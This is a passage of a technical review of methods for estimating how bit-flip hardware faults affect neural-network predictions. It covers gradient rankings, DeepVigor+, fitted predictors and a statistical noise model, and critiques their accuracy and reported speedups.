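Across all bits, the derivatives add almost nothing to a simple rule that ranks every weight's top bit first, then every weight's second bit, and so on. This agrees with the observation in *RAPID-DNN* (2026) that flips in the sign and higher-order bits typically do much more harm than flips in the lowest ones. In the medium ECON-T network, the top bits accounted for 71% of the total added error.

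The derivatives are more useful for deciding which weights matter. Among the top bits of the ECON-T networks, the gradient and Hessian scores both did far better than the order in which the software stores the weights. (For the medium network's Hessian score, the paper's text gives 0.508, but its chart shows 0.75.) In the CIFAR-10 network, the storage order did nearly as well as the Hessian. That order runs from the first layer to the last, so knowing a weight's layer was probably almost enough to rank it. The Hessian did only modestly better than the gradient throughout, so the gradient is a reasonable choice because it is simpler.

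These correlations are good enough to save effort but not to identify individual bits reliably. In the medium network, finding all of the most sensitive 1% of bits required checking the first 18% of the Hessian ranking. In a separate experiment, Weng and colleagues flipped 960 random bits at once, about as many as the chip would suffer between reloads. Protecting the 63.5% of bits that were sensitive to single flips prevented every error. They had identified those bits by exhaustive injection, so the result supports selective protection but doesn't test the Hessian ranking.

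FKeras ranks bits by significance first, so it places every top bit above every second bit, although some second bits proved more harmful than some top bits. If weight A has a gradient of 0.01 and weight B has one of 0.05, flipping A's top bit changes the loss by about 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, while flipping B's second bit changes it by about 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. A finite-step score would rank B's second bit above A's top bit.

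Even within a single weight, the top bit is not always the most harmful to flip. *PrioriFI* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2025) attributes the exceptions to masking by operations such as ReLU. Suppose an 8-bit weight of 0.5 multiplies an activation of 1, and the neuron's other inputs add up to zero. Flipping the top bit changes the weight to −1.5, so ReLU outputs 0 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.5. Flipping the second bit changes the weight to 1.5, so ReLU outputs 1.5, an error of 1.

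PrioriFI is a hybrid method that starts with the Hessian ranking and revises it as injection results come in. Even without revisions, following the Hessian order found half of the sensitive bits in a large ECON-T network 22.7 times as fast as a random order, and the revisions raised this to 37.5 times. For a network that processes data from a pixel detector, the speedup was 4.2 times without revisions and 6.0 times with them. For a CIFAR-10 network, the revisions made no real difference (7.0 times without them and 6.7 with them).

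## Estimating the probability that a fault changes the prediction

Scores based on gradients or curvature mainly rank components, whereas DeepVigor estimates their vulnerability factors. It finds the smallest error in each neuron that changes the prediction, then counts the bit flips that cause an error at least that large. Its successor, DeepVigor+, makes the calculation fast enough for networks with millions of neurons.

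### One threshold per neuron

Ahmadilivani and colleagues introduce the idea with a tiny network in which one neuron's output can rise by any amount or fall by up to 5.39 without changing the predicted class. In a network that small, solving one equation gives this threshold.

For larger networks, DeepVigor has to search for the thresholds. It first adds 10,000 to the neuron's output, runs the network, and calculates the gradient of a score that compares the logit of the original class with all the others. If the gradient is zero, the method assumes that no positive error in this neuron can change the prediction. Otherwise, the sign of the gradient determines whether to search below or above 10,000, and a logarithmic search finds the threshold to within 0.05. A second search, starting from −10,000, finds the negative threshold. DeepVigor skips neurons whose gradient is zero on more than 98%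 of the images, and this rule removed up to 48% of neurons from the search.

The thresholds differ from image to image, so the errors in a neuron fall into three ranges. An error in the non-vulnerable range changes the prediction on none of the images, and one in the vulnerable range changes it on all of them. In the semi-vulnerable range between these two, the outcome depends on the image.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues checked the ranges by flipping random bits in the neuron outputs of six networks, the largest of which was VGG-16. At least 99.95% of the faults DeepVigor classed as harmless left the prediction unchanged, and at least 99.95% of those it classed as critical changed it. On images the analysis had not used, the lowest figure was 99.91%. This is strong evidence because the test compares the method with injection for each individual fault. However, the percentages leave out the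 hardest cases, which are faults in the semi-vulnerable range, because these belong to neither class.

The high agreement also supports the search's assumption that if an error changes the prediction, every larger error in the same direction does too. This assumption can fail in a ReLU network. For example, an error of 4 might change the prediction, while an error of 16 also activates a neuron in a later layer that restores the original class. Such reversals seem to have been rare in these networks.

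DeepVigor's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. It averaged 9.1 runs per neuron in the original experiments, but the counts that Ahmadilivani and colleagues later published for six convolutional networks work out at 15 to 22. Exhaustive injection takes 32 runs per neuron, so DeepVigor saved only 31% to 53% of the runs on those networks.

### Sorting errors by powers of two

DeepVigor+ considers faults in a neuron's input activations and weights. It calculates the possible errors, searches for the thresholds, and then determines the vulnerability factor.

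To calculate the errors that faulty input activations can cause, DeepVigor+ flips the same bit in every input at once, subtracts the original inputs from the flipped ones, and multiplies each difference by its weight. It keeps the products separate because each is the error that one possible fault would cause. It repeats this for each of the 32 bit positions. For a neuron with 576 inputs, this gives the errors for all 18,432 possible flips without running the network at this stage.

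DeepVigor+ then sorts the errors into bins whose limits are powers of two, from 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) to 2¹⁰ (1,024), with matching bins for negative errors. It ignores errors smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹⁰ and treats those larger than 2¹⁰ as critical. The share of errors in each bin forms the error distribution. Only the limits of bins that contain errors are candidates for the threshold, so there are at most 42 values to try.

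A faulty weight needs different treatment, because its error spreads over a whole feature map and varies from position to position. DeepVigor+ replaces these varying errors with a single value for the whole map, so one search can cover all the weights in a filter. This explains most of the method's speed, but the single value only roughly approximates the real errors.

### Searching for the thresholds

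The second step starts by adding 1 to the neuron's sum and running the network. If the gradient is zero, DeepVigor+ treats positive errors in this neuron as harmless, sets the positive threshold $\delta^+$ to 1,024, and stops. Otherwise, it searches the candidates below 1 if the added 1 changed the prediction, and those from 1 upwards if it did not. The search begins in the middle of these candidates and continues until it finds the smallest one that changes the prediction. The same procedure with negative errors gives $\delta^-$.

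For the third step, let $F(x)$ be the share of the possible errors that are smaller than $x$. The vulnerability factor is the share of errors outside the two thresholds:

$$\text{VF} = 1 - \big[F(\delta^+) - F(\delta^-)\big]$$

DeepVigor+ does this for each of 100 images and averages the results.

### An invented example

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 0.5 and 3, with weights of 1 and 0.5 and no bias, so its sum is 2. The inputs are 32-bit floating-point numbers, which gives 64 possible flips. These flips change the neuron's sum as follows:

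| Error in the sum | Number of flips | Values |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | 3 | −3, −1.5 and −1 |
| −1 to 0 | 7 | −0.5 to −0.375 |
| 0 to 1 | 46 | 0.5 and below |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 1 | 22.5 |
| 256 to 512 | 1 | 382.5 |
| Above 1,024 | 4 | about 98,000 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Suppose also that the predicted class leads its only rival by 4.2, and that each unit added to the neuron's output reduces this lead by 1. Adding 1 leaves a lead of 3.2, so the threshold must be higher. The remaining candidates are 2, 8, 32 and 512, the upper limits of the occupied bins. Adding 2 leaves a lead of 2.2, but adding 8 puts the rival ahead by 3.8, so $\delta^+$ is 8. Negative errors only widen the lead, so DeepVigor+ sets $\delta^-$ to −1,024, and no flip in the table produces an error below that.

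Of the 64 errors, 58 are smaller than 8, so the vulnerability factor is 1 − 58/64, or 9.4%. The exact answer is 10.9%, because the true threshold is 4.2 and the error of 4.5 also changes the prediction. (The description of DeepVigor+ is inconsistent here, since one sentence defines the threshold as the candidate that does *not* change the prediction. With that definition, the threshold would be 2 and the factor would be correct in this case.)

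Five of the six errors above 8 come from the input of 3. The exponent of 3 contains seven zeros, and setting any of them to 1 makes the number larger, while the exponent of 0.5 has only two. A single flip can't raise an activation of zero above 2. Since ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, a large share of the flips in a real network's activations are harmless whatever the weights are.

### Combining neurons into layers and networks

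A layer has two vulnerability factors, one for activations and one for weights, which are the averages over its neurons and its filters. DeepVigor+ combines them in proportion to the number of values of each kind and then averages over the layers:

$$\text{MVF} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{N_l}{N_l+W_l}\,V_l^{\text{act}} + \frac{W_l}{N_l+W_l}\,V_l^{\text{wt}}\right)$$

MVF is the model vulnerability factor, and $L$ is the number of convolution layers. $N_l$ and $W_l$ are the numbers of activations and weights in layer $l$, and the two $V$ terms are the layer's vulnerability factors for activations and weights. If a layer has 6,000 activations with an average factor of 3% and 2,000 weights with an average factor of 1%, its combined factor is 2.5%.

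Ahmadilivani and colleagues describe the MVF as the probability that a fault in an activation or a weight changes the classification. But the MVF is an average that counts every layer equally, so this is true only if a fault is as likely to hit a small layer as a large one. Suppose one layer has 1,000 values and a factor of 4%, and another has 99,000 values and a factor of 1%. The formula gives 2.5%, but a fault in a randomly chosen value changes the prediction in only 1.03% of cases. Real layers differ even more in size. The first convolution layer of VGG-11 has 1,728 weights, while the largest convolution layers have about 2.4 million each.

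Using a plain average of the layer factors affects comparisons between networks. The reported MVFs range from 1.19% for VGG-16 to 2.76% for MobileNetV2. Ahmadilivani and colleagues observe that the deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-34 have lower factors than the shallower VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They also find that early layers tend to be more vulnerable than late ones. If so, adding late layers would lower the plain average even if it didn't make the network safer. The two VGG networks are also hard to compare because one classified ten kinds of image and the other a hundred. For a failure-rate calculation, it would be better to weight each layer's factor by the number of exposed bits in that layer.

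### Sampling channels and neurons

Analysing every neuron and filter still took about 22 hours for VGG-16 and 18.5 days for ResNet-34 on an A100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor. DeepVigor+ can instead analyse a random 10% of the feature maps in each layer. In each selected map, it analyses a number of neurons equal to the base-2 logarithm of the map's size. For a layer with 64 maps of 32 by 32 neurons, it selects seven maps and ten neurons in each, or 70 of the 65,536 neurons. The weight analysis uses the same kind of sample.

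Sampling each layer separately ensures that small layers aren't missed. A small sample works because neurons in the same map share a filter and tend to have similar factors. Ahmadilivani and colleagues warn that the method needs a larger sample after any post-training rearrangement of the weights among the channels.

They repeated the sampling 50 times and compared the results with the complete analysis. With 10% of the maps, the average error in a layer's factor was at most 0.053 percentage points. The largest single error was 1.25 points, for activations in MobileNetV2, and the largest in any other network was 0.39 points. Someone who analyses a network like MobileNetV2 should therefore repeat the sampling before relying on a single layer's factor.

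The MVF varied only slightly across eight batches of 100 images, and by less than 0.05 points when the batch size ranged from 20 to 200. This stability makes sense if most changed predictions come from flips that produce enormous values, since these change the prediction on almost any image. It also suggests that the factors depend more on the number format than on what the network has learned.

### Agreement with injection

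To check the complete analysis, Ahmadilivani and colleagues chose 15% of the channels in each of six networks and flipped every bit of every weight in their filters, one at a time. The mean absolute difference between the channels' measured and calculated factors ranged from 0.819 percentage points for VGG-11 to 0.978 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The researchers consider this acceptable because statistical injection often uses an error margin of 1 point.

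An error of 1 percentage point is small if the true factor is 30%, but not if it is 2%. For VGG-16, the mean absolute error was 0.938 percentage points and the MVF was 1.19%, so the typical error in a channel was about 79% of the network's average factor. For MobileNetV2, it was 32%. These ratios are rough because the MVF also includes activations and is itself an estimate.

An error of this size establishes little, because a method that gave every channel a factor of zero would do only slightly worse. Its mean absolute error would equal the average true factor, which for VGG-16 is about 1.19 points if the MVF is right, compared with 0.938 for DeepVigor+. A better constant guess could do better than DeepVigor+. If the true factors of a network's channels were spread evenly between 0.5% and 2.5%, giving every channel a factor of 1.5% would produce a mean absolute error of 0.5 points, but it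 would not show which channels to protect.

Errors in the calculated factors can also change how channels rank. If two channels have true factors of 1% and 2%, errors of 0.9 points in opposite directions change them to 1.9% and 1.1%, which reverses their order. DeepVigor+ might still rank channels well, for example if it overestimates all of them by a similar amount. A rank correlation between the calculated and measured factors would show whether it does, but Ahmadilivani and colleagues don't report one. They recommend the method for choosing which channels and layers to protect, which depends more on the order than on the average error.

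In a failure-rate calculation, a memory with a raw fault rate of 100 FIT contributes 1.19 FIT if its factor is 1.19%. If the factor could be wrong by 0.94 percentage points in either direction, the contribution could be between 0.25 and 2.13 FIT. Errors in different channels may partly cancel in the network's total, but the published figures ignore the direction of the errors, so they can't be used to determine how much cancels.

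The check also covered only weights. The paper doesn't compare the activation factors of DeepVigor+ with injection results, although activations account for most of the running time. The 99.95% agreement of the original DeepVigor can't substitute for this comparison, because that method searched for thresholds on a much finer scale and considered faults in a neuron's output instead of its inputs. The developers estimate that the original method's factors were accurate to within 0.1 points, about ten times better than those of DeepVigor+.

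### Where the approximations can fail

Ahmadilivani and colleagues attribute the remaining inaccuracy mainly to two approximations: rounding to powers of two and treating errors beyond 2¹⁰ as critical. The rounding matters when many possible errors lie between the true threshold and the nearest candidate, as the error of 4.5 did in the example. In 32-bit floating point, few possible errors fall in this range for a typical threshold, so the effect is usually small.

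The rule about large errors is more doubtful. A large positive error nearly always changes the prediction. But if the error makes the sum very negative, ReLU outputs zero, and most networks can tolerate one dead neuron or feature map. Ordinary weights are about equally likely to be positive or negative, so large errors could often be harmless.

It is also unclear how consistently the tool applies the rule. In a weight below 2, one of the 32 possible flips produces an enormous value. If every such flip counted as critical, nearly every filter would have a factor of at least 1/32, or 3.1%. But the highest MVF is 2.76%, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues found weights less vulnerable than activations. The tool apparently leaves out some of these flips, and the paper doesn't explain which.

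The mathematical argument for using powers of two also contains mistakes. DeepVigor+ treats the error from a flipped mantissa bit as independent of the exponent, although flipping the top mantissa bit changes 0.5 by 0.25 and 8 by 4. It also gives the error from a flip in the top exponent bit as 128 times the original value, when the flip multiplies the value by 2¹²⁸. These mistakes weaken the argument that powers of two are a natural way to group the errors, but they don't affect the error distribution, because DeepVigor+ gets its errors by actually flipping the bits.

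The zero-gradient shortcut can miss inactive neurons that a larger error would activate. For example, if a neuron's sum is −3, adding 1 has no effect, so DeepVigor+ sets the threshold to 1,024. The original DeepVigor avoids this mistake because its test error of 10,000 would activate the neuron.

For negative errors, the shortcut can fail even when the test error changes the prediction. If the sum is 0.5, subtracting 1 sets both the neuron's output and the gradient to zero. Losing that output may change the prediction, but the procedure checks the gradient first and stops. Checking the prediction first would fix this with almost no extra computation, since the network has already run. The shortcut skipped up to 26% of neurons. In 32-bit floating point, the effect of skipping them is limited because relatively few errors fall between an ordinary threshold and 1,024.

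The fault model for activations also assumes that a faulty input affects only one neuron. This is true of a register that supplies one multiplication, but a flipped bit in a memory buffer can reach hundreds of neurons, in which case DeepVigor+ underestimates the probability that the error changes the prediction. Ahmadilivani notes in his thesis that the method assumes each neuron in a layer has its own hardware, so chips that share hardware between neurons need a separate analysis.

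DeepVigor+ covers single-bit faults in the convolution layers of image classifiers. It justifies considering only single faults by citing a finding from circuit testing that tests for single faults also detect most multiple faults. But detecting a fault is different from estimating how likely it is to do harm. If each flip has a 2% chance of changing the prediction and the flips act independently, ten accumulated flips have an 18% chance of changing it. Flips that are harmless separately may also do harm together, and adding up single-fault factors would not account for that.

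### How much time the method saves

DeepVigor+ still needs several runs for every neuron it analyses. The paper gives an average of about six, but its counts for the complete analysis work out to between 3.5 runs per neuron for MobileNetV2 and 10.9 for VGG-16. The gain is much greater for weights, because one search covers a whole filter. Analysing all the filters in VGG-11 took 11,035 runs, compared with 295 million for exhaustive injection.

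Statistical injection is a more realistic benchmark. Of the versions compared, data-aware injection needed the fewest runs. It uses a preliminary analysis of each bit position to decide how many faults to sample there. With 10% of the channels, DeepVigor+ needed 14.9 to 26.9 times fewer runs than data-aware injection. It took from about 9 minutes for VGG-11 to 46 minutes for ResNet-34 to analyse both activations and weights on the A100.

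DeepVigor+ probably reduces the time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of runs, because it also has to calculate the error distributions. In the complete analysis of VGG-11's activations, each run took about 0.04 seconds on average. If an injection run took equally long, the 138,107 runs of data-aware injection would take about an hour and a half, roughly eleven times as long as DeepVigor+. By the same estimate, data-aware injection would take just under nine hours for ResNet-34. The saving is useful, but far short of the "days or weeks" that Ahmadilivani and colleagues mention in their abstract.

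Ahmadilivani and colleagues acknowledge that DeepVigor+ with sampling has a larger error than data-aware injection. Accepting a larger error would make injection faster too, since doubling the margin of error cuts the number of runs to roughly a quarter. A fair test would compare the running times of both methods at the same measured error.

The sampled version of DeepVigor+ gives factors for layers and the whole network within minutes, but it does not estimate them for the 90% of channels that it skips. An engineer who wants to choose which individual feature maps to protect needs the complete analysis of the filters, which took 6.4 hours for VGG-11 and 2.3 days for ResNet-34.

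### Networks with 8-bit integers

Factors calculated for 32-bit floating point don't apply to the same network in an integer format. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to flip bits in a memory chip holding the weights of VGG-11 and three ResNets. Accuracy fell sharply with 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point weights, while 8-bit and 4-bit integers were more resistant, especially in the larger networks. The 8-bit format was the best compromise.

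The October 2025 revision of the DeepVigor+ paper covers only 32-bit floating point and leaves integer formats to future extensions. Ahmadilivani's thesis describes QDeepVigor, which adapts the original DeepVigor to 8-bit integers. It finds the smallest positive and negative errors between −128 and 127 that change the prediction. Flipping a bit changes a stored integer by exactly a power of two, so QDeepVigor can then work out which bits can cause such errors. If the smallest harmful positive error is 20, for example, setting the bit worth 32 or 64 changes the prediction, but setting the bit worth 16 does not.

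QDeepVigor then averages the results for flips from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, as if each bit were equally likely to hold either value. After ReLU, most activations are small positive numbers whose high bits are 0, so flips in those bits usually go from 0 to 1. Ahmadilivani observes that flips from 0 to 1 are much more harmful than the reverse. Averaging the two directions could therefore make the factor of a neuron with such activations too low by as much as half. This may explain why no neuron in his three test networks had a factor of 50% or more.

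He used the factors to choose which neurons to protect. A threshold of 20% selected 17.9% of the neurons in a seven-layer fully connected network, 4.0% in LeNet-5 and 0.6% in AlexNet. Protecting these neurons reduced the accuracy lost to injected faults by a factor of 2.1 in the first network and 3.4 in the other two.

For LeNet-5 and AlexNet, these gains are too large to come from faults that strike all neurons with equal probability. In AlexNet, the average loss fell from about 5.2 to 1.6 points. But only 0.6% of such faults would hit a protected neuron, and even if each of those reduced the network's accuracy from 62.9% to zero, preventing them would save less than 0.4 points. The injection experiment must have hit the selected neurons more often than others, perhaps by picking a layer first and then a neuron within it. The results suggest that QDeepVigor finds neurons worth protecting,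 but they don't show how much protecting them would help if faults were spread evenly over the network.

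## Predicting vulnerability from a small number of injections

DeepVigor+ runs the network several times for every neuron it analyses, while gradient scores are much faster to compute but unreliable for large errors. As a compromise, hybrid methods fit a model to a small number of injections. This can save a great deal of computation, but researchers have hardly tested whether a fitted model still works for another network, data set or kind of fault.

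### One estimate for every parameter

Zhang and colleagues, from Osaka University, Hitachi and Kyoto University, trained their random forest to predict the average loss of accuracy over all the bits of a parameter:

$$V_i = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b} \Delta\text{acc}_{i,j}$$

Here $\Delta\text{acc}_{i,j}$ is the accuracy lost when bit $j$ of parameter $i$ flips, and $N_b$ is the number of bits. If one flip out of 32 lowers the accuracy from 90% to 10% and the other 31 don't change it, the vulnerability is 0.8/32 = 0.025.

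The forest uses four features: the parameter's absolute value, its gradient, the number of calculations that use it, and the position of its layer in the network. The number of calculations varies widely between layers. In VGG-11, a first-layer weight is used in 50,176 multiplications per image, while a weight in a fully connected layer is used in one.

Zhang and colleagues collect the training data in rounds. In each round, they pick random parameters, measure their vulnerability by injection, and calculate their features. They train the forest on 70% of the data collected so far and test it on the other 30%. They stop when a new round improves the accuracy by less than a set amount, such as 1%.

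They also avoid flips that are unlikely to matter. In floating point, they flip only exponent bits that are 0. In a positive 8-bit integer, they flip only the zeros to the left of the first 1, so for 32 (00100000) they flip the top two bits. This reduced the number of injections by 54.5% for floating-point ResNet-18, apparently compared with flipping all eight exponent bits, and by 27.1% for the 8-bit version. *TreeFI* (2026) similarly uses stored values for statistical injection, allocating more injections to the value ranges that most affect the failure rate.

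The table shows the R-squared of the predictions (1 would be perfect).

| Share of parameters injected | ResNet-18, 32-bit floating point | ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | YOLOv3-tiny, 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.57 | not reported |

For floating-point ResNet-18, 0.01% is only about 1,100 of 11 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues checked this network unusually thoroughly, injecting faults into every exponent bit of every parameter. For the other two, they checked 1% of the parameters.

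The 8-bit version needed 100 times as many parameters to reach an R-squared of just 0.57. Its mean absolute error was 0.001 at every sample size, even when the forest did worse than always predicting the average. Most parameters have a vulnerability close to zero, so a small absolute error doesn't show that the predictions are useful. The published check of DeepVigor+ has the same weakness.

Even the 0.82 may be less impressive than it looks. Nearly every floating-point weight has one bit that makes it enormous when flipped, so weights in the same layer may be about equally vulnerable. If vulnerability varies mostly between layers, a few injections per layer would give almost as good an estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared their forest with one that used only the gradient, but not with one that used only the layer's position.

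They estimate that the method takes 0.21 hours, compared with 733 hours for injecting faults into every parameter, which makes it 3,490 times faster. A longer version, *Vulnerability Estimation of DNN Model Parameters with Few Fault Injections* (2023), gives the same ratio. Both running times are calculated by assuming 2 milliseconds per image and 40 images per flip. The ResNet-18 experiments used 1,280 images per flip, which would take about six hours at that speed, though batching the images would be faster. The ratio would stay about the same because it comes mostly from testing only one parameter in 10,000.

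### When critical bits are rare

Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, predict whether each bit of a parameter is critical, meaning that flipping it reduces accuracy by more than the user can accept. Their features are the parameter's sign, the bit's position, the layer, and the feature map and filter channel numbers.

For an 8-bit LeNet-5 with a tolerated loss of 0.5%, an ordinary random forest classified 99.7% of the bits correctly but missed about two-thirds of the critical ones. Only 0.3% of the bits were critical, so labeling every bit harmless would also have been about 99.7% accurate. Traiola and colleagues then used a balanced random forest, which compensates for the shortage of critical examples. It missed almost none of the critical bits but wrongly flagged 6.1% of all bits, or about 20 for each critical one. This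 trade-off is usually worthwhile because a false alarm only wastes some memory on protection.

Fitting this model takes far more injections than testing all eight exponent bits of 1,100 parameters, which takes 8,800. Traiola and colleagues injected an average of 2.1 million faults into each version of ResNet-18, then trained a forest on the results in less than an hour.

The predictions determined which parameters received error correction. Adding check bits to every parameter of the 8-bit ResNet-18 would increase its memory by 50%. Protecting only the critical parameters increased it by 15%, including 12.5 percentage points for a bit on every parameter showing whether it was protected. For the floating-point version, selective protection needed only 11% less extra memory than full protection, because about 72% of the parameters still needed check bits.

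*RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026) uses a limited number of injections to find the smallest set of bit flips that ruins a large language model. It ranks parameters by gradient and size, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and trains a reinforcement-learning agent to add and remove faults. The paper reports 91.7% fault coverage with 847 tests, compared with 65.3% for 120,000 random ones. The method is useful for worst-case testing, but it doesn't estimate the vulnerability of every parameter.

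### Why variances add

In *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues model the combined effect of many faults as random noise. Consider a neuron with $m$ inputs. If input $i$ is wrong by $\Delta_i$, the neuron's sum is wrong by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose that the weights and errors are all independent and average zero. Each product then has a variance of $\text{var}(w) \times \text{var}(\Delta)$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. For terms that average zero, the covariance is the average of their product, which is also zero if they are independent. The variance of the error in the next layer is therefore

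$$\text{var}(\Delta_{l+1}) = m \,\text{var}(w_l)\,\text{var}(\Delta_l)$$

If we ignore the activation function, the same argument applies to the correct activations $x$, whose variance also grows by a factor of $m\,\text{var}(w_l)$. The relative error

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{var}(\Delta)}{\text{var}(x)}}$$

therefore stays the same from layer to layer. An error that is 10% of the typical activation where it arises is still about 10% at the output. Worst-case bounds such as Fep, by contrast, usually grow exponentially with depth. In simulations of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the relative error did vary between layers, but only within a small range.

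Faults in different layers each add their own error to the output. If these errors are independent and average zero, their covariances vanish too, which gives

$$r^2 = r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_L^2$$

where $r_l$ is the relative error at the output due to faults in layer $l$. Relative errors of 0.3 and 0.4 combine to 0.5, not 0.7. The rule also assumes that errors from one layer don't change how the network passes on errors from another, which is only approximately true because an error can switch a ReLU neuron on or off. Huang and colleagues tested the rule on 32 random combinations of error rates in the layers of 8-bit VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and it fitted the simulations well.

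### From relative error to accuracy

Adding variances doesn't require assuming a particular distribution, but converting them into a probability requires one. Huang and colleagues use the normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions is approximately normal if none of them dominates.

Suppose there are two classes with a margin of $M$, and each logit has an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. The error in the margin has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the probability of a correct prediction is

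$$\Phi\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 4 and a $\sigma$ of 2, this is 92%. The two logits lie 2 above and below their average, so the relative error in this case is 1. Halving it raises the probability to 99.8%, while doubling it lowers the probability to 76%.

The version for many classes matched simulations in which Huang and colleagues ran one image 10,000 times with random faults. It fitted less well for 10,000 different images, because the formula doesn't account for differences between images. They therefore replaced it with an S-shaped curve:

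$$\text{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{n} + \Big(\text{Acc}_0 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\frac{1+e^{-ms}}{1+e^{s(r-m)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of classes, $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy without faults, and $m$ and $s$ are constants fitted to four measurements. (The published formula has a plus sign in front of the second $1/n$, which would make the fault-free accuracy too high by $2/n$.) After fitting the curve, an engineer can measure the relative error $r$ and read the accuracy off the curve. This takes fewer images than measuring accuracy directly, because every error affects $r$, while accuracy changes only when an error changes a prediction.

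Meza, Weng and colleagues (2025) present SliceFI, an injection tool that doesn't run the whole network after each fault. It divides the network into slices, stores each slice's correct output, and estimates a bit's sensitivity from how far the faulty slice's output deviates from the stored one. This estimate loses little information if the relative error stays constant in later layers, but it can't account for masking that happens after the slice.

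### The three most fragile layers of VGG-11

Huang and colleagues used the model to choose which three of VGG-11's eight convolution layers to protect. Testing all 56 possible combinations on 10,000 images each would take 560,000 runs. They instead injected faults into one layer at a time, with 1,000 images per layer, and calculated the relative error of every combination from the eight results. When they checked all 56 by full simulation, protecting the three chosen layers gave the highest accuracy.

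They reduced the computation needed for the injections by flipping only top bits. In an integer format, flipping the top bit changes a value by $B$, the next bit by $B/2$, and so on. The squares of these changes add up to about $\tfrac{4}{3}B^2$, so the top bit accounts for three-quarters of the variance, and a fixed factor converts the result for top-bit flips to the result for random flips.

The paper reports a 560-fold saving in time, but testing eight layers with 1,000 images each takes 8,000 runs, which is 70 times fewer than the baseline. Faster injections may explain the rest of the saving, but counting 1,000 runs instead of 8,000 would also give a factor of 560.

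The comparison with 56 combinations also makes the problem look harder than it is. If squared relative errors add up, protecting the three layers with the largest values always leaves the smallest total, so sorting the eight layers is enough. *SANAI* (2026), a method for protecting weights against deliberate bit flips, sorts layers without the noise model. It flips bits in one layer at a time at a low rate, ranks the layers by the accuracy lost, and protects the most fragile ones until it reaches a set share of the weights. The noise model gives a reason to expect this approach to work.

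The formulas can't replace the eight measurements, however. They predict that one faulty weight causes a relative error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights in its layer, if faults change weights by the same amount relative to a typical weight in each layer. A flip in the first layer of VGG-11, with 1,728 weights, would then cause a relative error 37 times as large as one in the last convolution layer, with 2.36 million. But at a fixed error rate, the number of flips is proportional to the number of weights, and the combined error of independent flips grows with the square root of their number. The two effects cancel, so all layers should be equally fragile. *SANAI* found instead that a few early or narrow layers were fragile while the large late ones were robust.

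### Where the normal approximation fails

The approximation works best when there are many errors of similar size. At the error rate in the VGG-11 test, five flips per 100,000 bits, the 9.2 million convolution weights would contain about 7,400 flipped bits. A single particle strike may flip only one. Huang and colleagues repeatedly injected single faults into LeNet and found that the error can still look normally distributed after spreading through a few layers, although the fit was poor in the layer where the fault entered.

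The normal approximation fails when one exponent error is large enough to dominate the sum. For a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5, the root-mean-square error over all 32 flips is about 3 × 10³⁷, almost entirely due to the top exponent bit. Under a normal distribution with that spread, more than 99% of errors would exceed 10³⁵ in magnitude, but 31 of the 32 flips change the weight by at most 1. The estimated probability that a random flip ruins the network's prediction would therefore be close to one, when the true probability may be about one in 32.

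Huang and colleagues tested the noise model only with 8-bit and 16-bit integers, which can't produce the huge errors that floating point can. For floating point, it would be better to estimate the probability of a huge error separately and apply the noise model to the remaining bit flips.

Errors with a common cause are also a problem. A faulty filter weight produces errors across a whole feature map, and if the layer follows a ReLU, they all have the same sign because the activations the weight multiplies are never negative. If a filter in the next layer averages nine of these values, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 would give an average error with a standard deviation of 0.33, but identical errors would give one with a standard deviation of 1. Random positive and negative weights in the next layer would largely remove this effect, but trained filters aren't random.

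### Predicting vulnerability for each image

A fault that ruins a network's prediction for one image can leave its prediction for another unchanged. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that under random faults in AlexNet and the YOLO object detector, some images had a vulnerability close to zero while others were extremely sensitive. Protecting the same critical layers for every image therefore gives the less vulnerable images more protection than they need.

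Xue and colleagues use a small graph neural network to predict vulnerability while the network being assessed is in use. A graph neural network processes graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Here, one node represents the input image, each of the others represents a layer, and the edges follow the flow of data. Each node starts with a short list of numbers, made by shrinking the image or the layer's weights with max pooling. The graph neural network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours in three processing steps, then labels each node as vulnerable or not.

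Xue and colleagues get their training labels from injection. They flip random bits in the image or in the results of a layer's arithmetic, measure the loss of accuracy, and label anything with an above-average loss as vulnerable. Because the label is relative, a "vulnerable" layer in a robust network may be safer than a "non-vulnerable" one in a fragile network.

The predictor was more than 95% accurate on several of the five combinations of network and data set tested, all of which used 8-bit numbers. It was generally more accurate for vulnerable nodes than for the others, so its accuracy didn't come from labeling every node harmless. On the YOLO task, it also did better than gradient-boosted decision trees, the best of three simpler methods.

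The design limits how much the layers' labels can depend on the image. Information about the image moves one edge per processing step, so in three steps it reaches at most three layers into the network. If the edges join only consecutive layers, as in the paper's example, later layers get the same label for every image, and most of the adaptation must come from the image's own label.

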